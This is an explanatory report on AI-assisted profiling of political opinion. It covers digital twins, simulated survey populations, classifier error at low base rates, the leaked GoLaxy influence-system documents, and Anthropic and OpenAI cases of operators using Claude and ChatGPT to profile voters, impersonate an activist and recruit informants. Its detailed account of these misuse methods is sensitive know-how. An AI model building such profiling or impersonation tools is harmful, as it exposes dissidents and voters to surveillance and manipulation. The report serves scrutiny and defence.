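Long interviews have given much better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that used an interview with each participant to build a "digital twin", a model that answers as that person would. The twins scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, while models given only demographic information scored 0.74. A score of 1 means a model predicts people's answers as accurately as they repeat their own when asked again later.

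Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test of the idea. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then measured 164 outcomes in 19 new studies with the same people. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 means every answer matched. Models given only 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology, scored 0.746. Models given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

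The extra information helped more with ranking people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their sense of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Every guess is wrong by one point, but the twins' answers put the two people in the right order. A campaign needs this ranking to find the people most open to a message. Even so, the average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, and lower for political questions. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Switching to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not change the overall result.

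Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they measure success. The interview study calculated its correlations across the questions each person answered. A model can score well on this measure by predicting that almost everyone approves of some things more than others. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people answering the same question, which tests whether the model can distinguish one person from another. They also note that the interview transcripts are not public, so nobody outside the project can check how closely the interviews resembled the test questions.

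### Simulated populations

A simulated population is a set of model-generated respondents meant to answer as a real population would. The operator describes a person to the model, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree, and has it answer a questionnaire as that person, then repeats this with thousands of other descriptions. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to generate 60,360 simulated Singaporeans for only about $300. A campaign could test messages on such a population without anyone else seeing them. Armed forces have also built simulations of foreign populations.

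Interest grew after Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election survey. GPT-3's simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). Work by Bisbee and colleagues, cited in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), soon showed that simulated answers could misrepresent how opinions vary within a population and its subgroups.

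Researchers can check a simulated population against a survey by comparing each simulated person with the real person it imitates, comparing the totals for each question, or testing whether the same opinions go together. A simulated population can match the totals and still give people the wrong combinations of opinions. In the hypothetical district, 3,000 residents distrust the police and 2,500 think the vaccine causes infertility. If the two views were unrelated, about 750 people would hold both, but if both came from distrust of the state, the figure might be 2,000. A propagandist who wanted to link the two grievances would need to know which figure was closer to the truth.

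Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compared whole sets of 100 answers. For each real person, they found the most similar simulated person and measured the distance between them. They took the distance within which 95% of the real people had a simulated match and divided it by the equivalent distance between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A result of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another real sample would be.

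Six models' simulated respondents scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one American survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on another, where lower scores mean a closer match to real people. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, whether or not the answers made sense together, did better, at 1.16 and 1.25. A statistical formula that also reproduced how pairs of answers went together scored 1.04 and 1.09. The program and the formula had an advantage over the models because they had access to the real survey answers. Larger models and different settings sometimes beat the random program, but none beat the formula.

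The match is poor partly because simulated people are too alike. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 94% of the outcomes. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls this variance collapse. Training models on human feedback may contribute, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cautions that nobody has established the cause.

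Variance collapse hides people with strong views even if the average is right. Suppose support for an armed group in the district follows a bell curve, with an average of 5 on a ten-point scale and a standard deviation of 2. About 670 of the 10,000 residents would score above 8. If the simulation had the same average but half the standard deviation, it would show only about 13. An analyst might conclude that the group had almost no committed supporters.

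The remaining differences are partly stereotypes. Each twin in Peng and colleagues' study had more than 500 answers from the person it imitated, but the twins' answers were still closer to the demographic models' than to those people's. The twins were more accurate for people who had more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. They also expressed more trust in others and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the real participants did. Lam and colleagues found that their simulated Singaporeans' average opinions were moderately accurate, but the relationships between those opinions bore little resemblance to those among real Singaporeans.

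The evidence is less favourable for predicting how people will respond to a message, which is what a campaign would most like to know. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which 341 people rated political statements, saw how others had rated them and could then change their answers. Twelve open-weight models answered in the participants' place, using their demographic details and personality scores. The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and people's was 0.31. In 11 of the 12 models, changes of opinion followed the views of others more closely than people's did. A propagandist who tested a false consensus on such a simulated population would probably overestimate how well it worked. The study used short descriptions of participants and no leading commercial models, so better simulations may be possible.

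Simulated averages can still be a useful first guess when a real survey is impossible. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' average answer was typically about as accurate as the average of ten real people's answers. That accuracy is poor for a survey but may be enough for a propagandist choosing between two slogans.

### Why a good estimate can produce a bad list

Suppose that 10% of a platform's 10,000 users support a movement, and a classifier flags 85% of supporters (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of non-supporters unflagged (its specificity). It flags 850 of the 1,000 supporters and 900 of the 9,000 non-supporters. That is 1,750 people, or 17.5% of users, and fewer than half of them are supporters.

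The correction from the first section recovers the true share:

(0.175 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.10

That is enough for a researcher studying the movement's popularity but, as in the hypothetical district, not for a police force that wants names. The list also gets worse as support becomes rarer, although the classifier stays exactly the same:

| Users who support the movement | Users flagged, out of 10,000 | Supporters among those flagged |
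|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,750 | 49% |
| 1% | 1,075 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,008 | 0.8% |

A tool's results on equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats are therefore weak evidence of how well it would find members of a small minority. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 89% figure and sell the tool to a security service looking for one person in a thousand.

Analysts estimating a view's prevalence in a population also need to measure error rates more precisely when the view is rare. If the specificity is really 88% and the analyst assumes 90%, the corrected estimate is 12.4% for a movement with 10% support, but 3.6% for one with 1% support, more than three times the true figure.

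If a security service listed only people flagged on two separate posts, and the errors on those posts were independent, about 89% of the people on the list in the 10% example would be supporters. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads someone's sarcasm or dialect once will probably do so again. Even a correct flag shows only that someone expressed support, not that they joined or helped the movement.

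The harm from a mistake depends on what the operator does next. Sending a vaccine leaflet to 900 people who didn't need it wastes paper, but detaining 900 people for views they don't hold seriously harms them and may turn some into supporters of those views. Oded considers the Reddit classifier unfit for judging individuals, and did not publish user profiles because others could use them for targeting or harassment during the war.

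### Silent users and fake accounts

Even perfect labels would describe only the people who post, and a small share of them write most of the posts. Of the 40,280 Debate.org users with recorded votes, about 14% had enough votes to be included in Malone and colleagues' study, and they had cast about 62% of all the votes. On Reddit, the two sides in the Israel-Gaza debate produced similar numbers of comments in late 2024 and early 2025, but pro-Israel users wrote more comments each. Counting each comment as a person would therefore have overestimated the number of pro-Israel users relative to the other side. The classifier also found no stance in 69% of all the comments, but the people who wrote them may still have had opinions.

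Social media posts leave out people without internet access, people who read but don't post, and people who are afraid to post. When pollsters have too few older women, for example, they give more weight to those who did answer. An analyst of posts often has to guess age and sex first, which adds more error. Weighting also assumes that older women who post think like those who don't, and there may be no way to check this without asking the women who don't post.

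Fake accounts add nonexistent people to the sample. Suppose 10% of the platform's 9,500 real users support the movement, and one operator runs another 500 accounts that all praise it. Apparent support, counted by account, rises to 14.5%. If each real user posts once and each fake account posts ten times, 41% of the posts are supportive. Correcting for labelling errors cannot remove this bias, because the classifier has labelled the fake posts correctly. Counting accounts instead of posts reduces the bias, but an analyst still has to find and remove the fake accounts. A survey of randomly chosen residents would avoid the fake accounts and reach many of the people who never post, but it would again need interviewers.

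## The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company, offered Chinese state agencies a single system for monitoring what people post, labelling their views, identifying the people who matter most and responding to them. The main evidence is 399 pages of leaked company documents, mostly in Chinese. They show clearly what GoLaxy wanted to build but contain much less information about how well any of it worked.

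GoLaxy grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research institution. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, traces the company to a software laboratory that dates from 1998 at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology. GoLaxy's chairman is also the institute's deputy director. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that the company was valued at a modest $44.2 million in August 2022.

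In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to the documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* says he pasted chunks of the Mandarin text into a language model to find out what he had. He then showed the files to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first "very skeptical". The New York Times broke the story on 5 August, and Vanderbilt published the papers in stages. The leaker was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to a copy of the Times report in the AI Incident Database. Most of the papers are undated, and the rest are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

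### Pitches, plans and finished work

GoLaxy's fullest sales pitch is a script for a presentation to the Academy's leaders. It apparently dates from 2020, since the speaker refers to Hong Kong's national security law as recent. He says a team of more than 50 people built the system, called GoPro, without any state project or funding. He also admits that it is only the first step of a long march and falls short of what the country needs.

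In its planning slides for 2021, the team expected to spend the year on internal development and to settle on its core users only in 2022 or 2023. A sales sheet for 2020 lists a target of 42 million yuan for the security department, including 22 million assigned to three salespeople the company had yet to hire. A specification from March 2024 describes what programmers should build, but several headings contain only a note that the requirements are undecided and the user wants very few steps.

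The papers contain little finished work, the strongest kind of evidence. The clearest example is a weekly report on public opinion in Taiwan, which GoLaxy signed and dated 1 December 2023.

### The parts of the system

GoPro had four parts. The first monitored political mood. GoLaxy said it collected material from eight million sources on places including Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. Software grouped this material by each day's main political events and estimated where the leading media outlets and social media accounts stood on them. This is the stance detection described in the previous section, done on a very large scale. The second part identified the people and organisations behind an event.

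The third helped staff write by continuing passages, suggesting source material, rewording drafts several ways and generating long texts. GoLaxy also proposed finding disagreements on the opposing side and using them, for example by quoting Elon Musk's remarks on China's handling of Covid-19 against Western critics. The pitch predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what the company could write today. Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy has since credited DeepSeek's language models with improving its monitoring.

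The fourth part distributed the messages. GoLaxy said it had hundreds of automated accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, and that staff could use one control panel to make them post, comment and repost.

The pitch to the Academy leaves out the last step, measuring whether the earlier steps changed people's minds. A longer research proposal in the files lists this as a subject still to be studied. The proposal divides audiences into hostile targets, the general public and "metastable" groups, which seems to mean people whose loyalties could shift either way.

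### Three thousand names from Hong Kong

In the script, GoLaxy says it monitored 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and found over 3,000 main figures connected with the national security law, along with more than 100 opinion leaders. It would then record their habits, political leanings and views, so that propagandists had precise targets.

A shorter version of the pitch gives the same totals but describes a different search. In that version, the 3,000 came from 9.66 million Twitter users as well as the 180,000 in Hong Kong, and they were involved in two events. The second event was a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state. At least one version must be wrong or carelessly worded. Neither explains how the software chose anyone, beyond calling the method "broad-spectrum association".

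Even the figure of 180,000 probably rests on guesswork. In a note on their profiling system, GoLaxy's researchers say they had gathered more than 170,000 accounts possibly belonging to people in Hong Kong, after software inferred where the users were. They were aiming for 200,000 of the about 750,000 Hong Kong users they believed Twitter had. Each profile would give the person's sex, age, occupation, location and education. A separate design for analysing groups of accounts has fields for real name, email address and birthday, and includes follower and post counts. It also lists each user's topics and keywords, which are the closest it comes to recording opinions.

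The company gives no error rate. If the software wrongly picked 1% of the ordinary users, nearly 1,800 of them would be on the list.

GoLaxy presented the people who had spoken up about the national security law as people to argue with online, and neither version of its pitch mentions arrests. But the shorter version names the Ministry of State Security as a user of the technology, and a list of these people could also help the police decide whom to investigate under the law.

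### Parties, households and swing figures in Taiwan

Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, analysed the files on Taiwan. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) and the Taipei Times (2026) both report its findings. The database is enormous, but only small parts of it seem to be about what anyone believes:

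| Record | Number | Reported information on political views |
|---|---|---|
| Household registrations, from closed sources | about 23 million | None |
| Civic associations | nearly 24,000 | None |
| Religious organisations | over 13,000 | None |
| Companies | 1,478 | None |
| Detailed files on politicians | 170 | Party affiliation |
| Political parties | 75 | Ideology and "attitude toward China" |

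The entries on parties belong to a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the links between them. A user can follow the links from a party to its leader, then to an office and a point on a map. Taiwan's "pan-green" camp stresses a separate Taiwanese identity, while the "pan-blue" camp favours closer ties with the mainland. GoLaxy's graph could find pan-green politicians who were leading campaigns against China in a particular place, and pan-blue members who held key positions in Taiwan's institutions. According to the Taipei Times, GoLaxy connected the records to more than 6.2 million news articles and posts, and marked about 5,000 social media accounts as targets.

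The 75 parties' attitudes to China are easy to record because parties publish them. The household register is more worrying. It has roughly one record for every resident of Taiwan, and anyone who matched those records to social media accounts could link political opinions to names and addresses. Neither account of the files reports that GoLaxy had done this.

In another project, staff were to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into four groups: hardliner, friendly, swing and objective. Each group was to contain at least 1,000 key people, whom GoLaxy could then link to divisive campaigns. The Taipei Times writes as though the groups already existed, but The Online Citizen describes them as a goal, which fits the wording "at least" better.

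The categories resemble the friendly-to-hostile scale in NATO's doctrine, but the minimum could force staff to misclassify people. If Taiwan has only 600 prominent people who could go either way on China, staff who have to list 1,000 would need to add 400 who don't fit. News articles also mostly quote politicians, academics and business leaders, so this would have mapped Taiwan's elite and left out most voters. For ordinary audiences, GoLaxy planned at least 100 invented characters who would chat with people in Mandarin, English and Hoklo (commonly known as Taiwanese). The characters would be based on simulations of how the audience thought and talked.

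### The weekly report

The report of 1 December 2023, six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, covers the previous seven days. GoLaxy counted 634,448 items of online content, of which about 539,000 were interactions such as likes, comments, shares and views, and 66,805 were items from Taiwanese media. The remaining 27,986 were social media posts, in a country of 23 million people.

The analysts charted how much attention each camp received and how much of it was favourable. For instance, only 6% of the reaction was positive when Hou Yu-ih, the candidate of the pan-blue Kuomintang, proposed letting mainland students take jobs in Taiwan. The analysts do not explain how they measured this or how often they mislabelled reactions. They blame the poor reception partly on the governing Democratic Progressive Party's strong attacks on the idea, so the 6% may reflect the views of that party's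 online supporters as much as those of the public.

Much of the rest is political commentary that a good newspaper might print, including judgements about who had gained from each controversy. The commentary was partly right. The analysts expected a contest between the two big parties and thought that the third candidate, Ko Wen-je, would probably be pushed to the margins because his support in the polls had dropped below 20%, but he won 26% of the vote.

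The report ends with four pieces of advice to "our side". Three are to watch and prepare for events, including a possible victory by the governing party. The fourth is to mobilise a "cyber army" against that party's claims that the Kuomintang was selling Taiwan out to China. It is unclear whether anyone acted on this advice, but it is the strongest evidence in the files that GoLaxy measured opinion to help somebody change it.

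### The 117th Congress

According to Doublethink Lab's analysis, as reported by The Online Citizen, GoLaxy's American dashboard has data on all members of the 117th US Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 117th Congress* (2022) dates that Congress to 2021–2022, which fits the dates on the leaked papers. The true number of members profiled is therefore over 500, many of whom had left office by the time of the leak. Early coverage said that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members, which is almost certainly a misreading of "117th". Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) calls them sitting lawmakers, and The Record says they were Republicans.

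The dashboard also covers over 4,000 political figures, 5,000 journalists and about 20,000 companies. A directory of legislators is not sinister by itself, since any embassy keeps one. The 2024 specification goes further, with a template for following that year's presidential election. The template would label public comments as positive, negative or neutral and describe the followers of popular accounts by age, education, occupation and the share who were single. However, the programmers were to collect figures from American polling organisations to find out who supported each candidate.

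### Did anyone use it?

According to the shorter pitch, parts of GoPro were already in use at the government's Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, the Ministry of State Security, a military intelligence bureau and units of the Strategic Support Force, which then handled information warfare for the armed forces. A project overview on page 379 lists other clients, including China's internet regulator, the Taiwan Affairs Office and Unit 61716, a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

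These lists are fairly credible. Lying to the Academy's leaders about working for state security would have been a serious risk, and Ohlberg found that GoLaxy also named security and military clients on its public website. But a client might have bought anything from the whole system to a weekly report. In undated internal slides, GoLaxy's staff complained that they lacked special data and real operations to work on when writing reports for officials. They suggested attaching themselves to a base and a bureau, whose names they replaced with asterisks. These complaints suggest that GoLaxy's product was not in full use across the security services.

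Doublethink Lab is confident that GoLaxy ran four social media accounts. Engineers whose names and photographs appear in the papers had followed or befriended two of them, which is also evidence that the papers are real. Four is far fewer than the hundreds in the pitch, though researchers would find few accounts if GoLaxy hid them well. Ohlberg says the accounts researchers found were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of any sophisticated campaign.

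GoLaxy told the Times that the reporting was "misinformation", that it was not building a bot network and that it had done no work related to Hong Kong or other elections. It said its products mainly used open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on US officials. It also says it is not affiliated with any government agency, which is hard to reconcile with its chairman's second job. The denial about elections is even harder to believe, because the weekly report is almost entirely about elections and has the company's name at the end. After the Times contacted it, GoLaxy started removing references to its government work from its website. This doesn't show that it was running a covert campaign, because a firm embarrassed by legal work might be just as likely to remove them.

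Some of the strongest statements about GoLaxy go beyond this evidence. Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the company was "already undertaking such operations". The introduction to their archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*, also says the company deploys propaganda at scale. Vanderbilt University (2025) was more careful, writing that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), Benson and Goldstein say only that the firm "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

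Nobody has published a measurement of how many people GoLaxy's messages reached or persuaded. GoLaxy told the Academy that GoPro had produced "a certain political effect" in the relevant state departments, which means among its customers rather than its targets. In Taiwan, the governing party's candidate, Lai Ching-te, won the election that the weekly report covered. The files don't show whether he would have won by more without Chinese interference.

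### China's market in public opinion

GoLaxy is one of many such firms. Ohlberg describes a large and competitive industry that exists mainly because Chinese officials are afraid of their own public. A scandal that spreads online can damage an official's career. In 2009 GoLaxy was already using the previous year's scandal over Sanlu's contaminated milk powder to sell its monitoring system. In 2016 a central government directive made offices at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus now routinely pay for software that warns them when criticism is spreading faster.

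No single company dominates the market. Beijing TRS, a publicly listed company whose customers include the Ministry of State Security, specialises in predicting election results. Many suppliers belong to state media groups such as People's Daily and Xinhua, and others, like GoLaxy, came out of research institutes. Another of these is Zhongke Wenge, an offshoot of the Academy's Institute of Automation, whose researchers hold shares in the company.

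Several firms also sell software for managing people who post comments on the government's behalf. Administrators use it to assign tasks and talking points and check who has done the work. Most of these systems, which suppliers call "smart", still depend on human commenters. China's Communist Youth League alone organises about 20 million part-time volunteers.

This domestic business gives the firms steady income and years of practice, but it doesn't prepare them especially well for work abroad. At home, the authorities can delete any posts that the commenters fail to drown out. The authorities can't do that on Facebook, and few of the firms' staff write convincing English, let alone Hoklo, though language models help with the writing. Demand for work on foreign platforms is also growing. Ohlberg reports that even officials in small cities with few foreign connections now want their suppliers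 to cover Western platforms, in case a local scandal starts there. Sanctions on GoLaxy alone would therefore leave these customers with plenty of other suppliers.

Some of the Academy's offshoots concentrate on watching individuals (person targeting). A second leak, in September 2025, came from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system and has exported its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Benson and Goldstein found that Geedge combined each person's internet traffic, location and social contacts into one profile. Its researchers were exploring whether language models could use such data to predict what people it considered "harmful" would do next, and with whom.

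It is not known how well the predictions work. By 2024 the researchers were short of the advanced chips that AI models run on and had shifted towards knowledge graphs, the older technique that GoLaxy used for Taiwan's parties. Benson and Goldstein attribute the shortage largely to American export controls, which restricted the sale of chips but did not stop people in China from using American models over the internet.

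## Profiling operations found on commercial AI services

When people use an American model over the internet, the company that runs it has records of what they did. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic used such records to find people who were using Claude to profile voters, dissidents and possible informants. Four of these operations built something close to a belief map. They are better evidence than GoLaxy's sales pitches because they show what people actually used a model to do.

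Anthropic published only its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common such work is. The company relies on public reporting, other companies' data and its own searches to learn what happened after an operation launched. Outsiders can't check the account records behind its attributions. The cases probably over-represent careless people. One group of Iranian propagandists used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and foreign phone numbers to hide, but told Claude where they worked. A more careful group, or one that ran a model on its own computers, might never appear in a company's report.

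### Malaysia's 222 constituencies

The largest map covered Malaysian voters, and Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operator loaded census figures, election data and millions of voter records, and used Claude to build software that profiled voters in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It aimed to exploit disputes over race, religion and royalty.

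The software mostly mapped places, and Anthropic does not describe it reading anyone's posts or interviews to learn what they thought. Census and election figures show who lives in a constituency and how it voted, but they leave a lot of doubt about who voted for whom. Suppose 60% of a constituency's voters belong to one ethnic group, and one party wins 55% of the vote. The share of the group that voted for that party could be anywhere from 25%, if everyone outside the group voted for it, to 92%, if nobody outside the group did. An analyst can narrow this range by comparing many constituencies, but only by assuming that group members vote similarly in different places.

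The platform could also act on its map, because it ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. The site rewrote real Malaysian journalism and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming them. The operators produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. When Claude researched the allegations, it found nothing to support them.

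The sellers marketed their product as a "military-grade" system for political operations. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. A dashboard for a senior official recorded figures in the millions, but the operator's own software produced them, and artificial views are not evidence of what voters saw.

The accounts and the site were running when Anthropic intervened. Anthropic rated the operation two on the Breakout Scale because its content was on several platforms but had not spread to real communities. Anthropic does not report any message that the operators sent to one constituency but not another, so the most elaborate part of the platform may never have affected what anyone read.

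BBS denies any "involvement, knowledge, or approval". According to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), the company is investigating whether people previously associated with it used its name, and plans to file a criminal complaint. Anthropic also said that the operator had tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. According to Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), the regulator replied that it had no part in the activity and such work was outside its mandate.

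### Psychological files on people in Iran

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, is an exiled opposition group that rejects both the Islamic Republic and the return of the monarchy. Anthropic linked the MEK to an operation in which at least four participants worked for the official media of the group's political front. Anthropic thinks someone was probably directing the work centrally, but could not verify this.

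The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran, sorted by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist to copy his style, then used it to impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. They also used 51,944 archived messages to compile psychological files on dozens of people.

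If there were 50 files, the archive would hold about 1,000 messages per person, counting both sides of the conversation. The messages may also have been unusually candid, because people in Iran have good reason to hide their politics from a pollster or a stranger, but these people thought they were talking to someone they knew. This deception made them easier to profile and meant they could not consent to it. Anthropic gives no measure of the files' accuracy, which the experiments on inferring personality from writing give reason to doubt.

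Anthropic believes the profiles probably helped the operators tailor messages, and says one of the operators' aims was recruitment inside Iran. The operators sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 of the activist's contacts at once. For wider audiences, they made videos of invented, ordinary-looking Iranians promoting the movement's programme, and ran Instagram accounts whose first posts avoided mentioning the MEK.

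This operation was fully live, and Anthropic also rated it at two. Anthropic could not confirm how many real people had responded to the public posts. The rating is an even poorer guide to the effect of the private conversations, where a message from a trusted friend might matter more than thousands of views. The files themselves were also dangerous. If Iran's security services had obtained them, they would have learned the names, politics and past arrests of people in contact with an exiled opposition group.

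### Six groups of Gulf and Iranian users

The surveillance project that sent Claude posts in batches of about 25 was a commercial product. Anthropic concluded that the operator was S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which seems to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or someone working for it. Anthropic also concluded that the likely customers were Arabic speakers in the Gulf.

The system sorted social media users into six groups: urban, rural, youth, military, clerical and diaspora. It also separated diaspora users who supported their government from those who opposed it. The groups overlap. A 20-year-old conscript from Tehran is urban, young and in the military, so if the system allowed only one label per person, the size of each group would depend partly on which label the model tended to assign in such cases. Most of the groups are based on demographics rather than beliefs.

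After labelling the posts, the system produced briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government reports. These gave sentiment scores for each Gulf nationality and recommended messages to counter hostile views. The operator had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts and used Claude to write posts in four languages for characters on both sides of Iranian politics.

In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a brochure from the same vendor that offered to use fake accounts to enter private chat groups, collect lists of members and break into their devices. Anthropic found no evidence that the operator had reached those stages before the account was banned. The project was still a pilot and had no measured reach, so nobody knows whether its counternarratives would have persuaded anyone.

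### Looking for informants among Uyghurs in Syria

Anthropic found someone working in Chinese who was using Claude to recruit informants with access to units of the new Syrian army that ethnic Uyghurs have joined. It judged with low confidence that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region of China. The Chinese government considers their units in Syria terrorist organisations.

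Software other than Claude copied messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese, matched people's identities across platforms and picked out those who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police could pressure. Only disillusionment concerns what a person believes, while the other criteria are circumstances a recruiter could exploit.

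The operator, who knew no Arabic, then had Claude rate how approachable each candidate was, write to them in Syrian dialect, and translate their replies as they arrived. The conversations lasted several days and included offers of payment. Claude also formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to an intelligence officer.

Anthropic doesn't say how many people the operator contacted or whether any of them agreed to become informants. It also doesn't give the operation a Breakout rating, but a rating would be of little use because the operation could succeed by recruiting a single person without publishing anything.

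### Two state filing systems

The Chinese religious affairs unit mentioned in the first section also wanted leverage over its targets. Its templates covered each target's China-related activities, scandals and *zhuāshǒu* ("grab handles"), a party term for weaknesses officials can exploit. The targets ranged from Catholic cardinals and leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church to private citizens.

An Iranian unit chose 39 opposition accounts after analysing 155,216 tweets. It belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Anthropic describes a case-management system, shared by the unit and a sister unit, in which a person's file contained their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab for "action". Anthropic does not say what happened to the 39 accounts.

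### Requests for monitoring tools

OpenAI has mostly described people asking ChatGPT to help them plan profiling systems. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives two Chinese examples. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs were travelling. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency used the tools.

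OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against the government's critics. According to the reports, teams were apparently already using AI to monitor and profile people, with models other than ChatGPT, mainly open-weight ones on their own computers.

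In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described another request from China. The user asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest ways to collect it.

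Anthropic's customers went further than OpenAI's, since they had Claude write the software, label the posts or both. This may reflect a change over the year, but the evidence is weak because the two companies have different customers and choose which cases to publish. In 2025 OpenAI thought it was seeing individual users, and called its findings a "limited snapshot". By 2026 Anthropic had found a Chinese state security bureau that was writing a manual on AI for its own staff.

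### How far the messages spread

Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. An operation is rated one if it stays in a single community on a single platform. It is rated two if it is on several platforms but hasn't spread beyond its own accounts, or if it has reached several communities on one platform. It is rated three if it has reached several communities on several platforms. The rating is four if mainstream media have carried the operation and five if celebrities have amplified it. It is six if the operation has prompted a policy response or some other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

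| Operation | Reported by | Profiling | Main channels | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Anthropic | None reported | Fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| Chinese posts on US technology and tariffs | OpenAI | Request for a monitoring system | Fake X accounts | 1 |
| Malaysian voter platform | Anthropic | Voters in 222 constituencies | Fake X accounts, fake news site | 2 |
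| MEK-linked operation | Anthropic | People inside Iran | Own media, Instagram, impersonation | 2 |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic | 18 members of the European Parliament, and journalists | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Russia's Rybar network | OpenAI | None reported | Popular Telegram and X accounts | 3, upper end |
| Russian commentary on African politics | OpenAI | None reported | African news websites | 4, lower end |
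| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Opposition politicians | Daily radio broadcasts | 4 |

The two operations that profiled ordinary people on a large scale were both rated two. Those rated four had a radio station or persuaded news websites to publish their articles. This suggests that a campaign that maps a population's beliefs well but has no audience will struggle, although the companies interrupted some operations early and may not have seen all the profiling in the others.

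A Rybar user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The most popular tweet also got more views per follower, so wording or timing may have contributed, but the size of the existing audience mattered most.

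Ratings can change as researchers learn more. OpenAI first rated a Russian operation called Stop News a three because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. It lowered the rating to two after outside researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to put their content on the sites.

The scale is least useful when the target is one person. The Chinese police user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. That is a poor result for a campaign meant to change public opinion. But the user also claimed that harassment had made some dissidents post less or stop altogether. In one case operators had spread a fake obituary of a living activist, which can hurt the victim even if hardly anyone else reads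 it. OpenAI could not verify every claim, but it found that X had restricted the account of a dissident whom the user described trying to suppress.

### Refusals and rewording

Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, including dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents. It also forbids networks of coordinated fake accounts. The company can ban customers who break these rules, but it first has to recognise the misuse. A surveillance vendor and a political scientist might both ask a model, in the same words, to label 25 posts by political leaning. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request alone.

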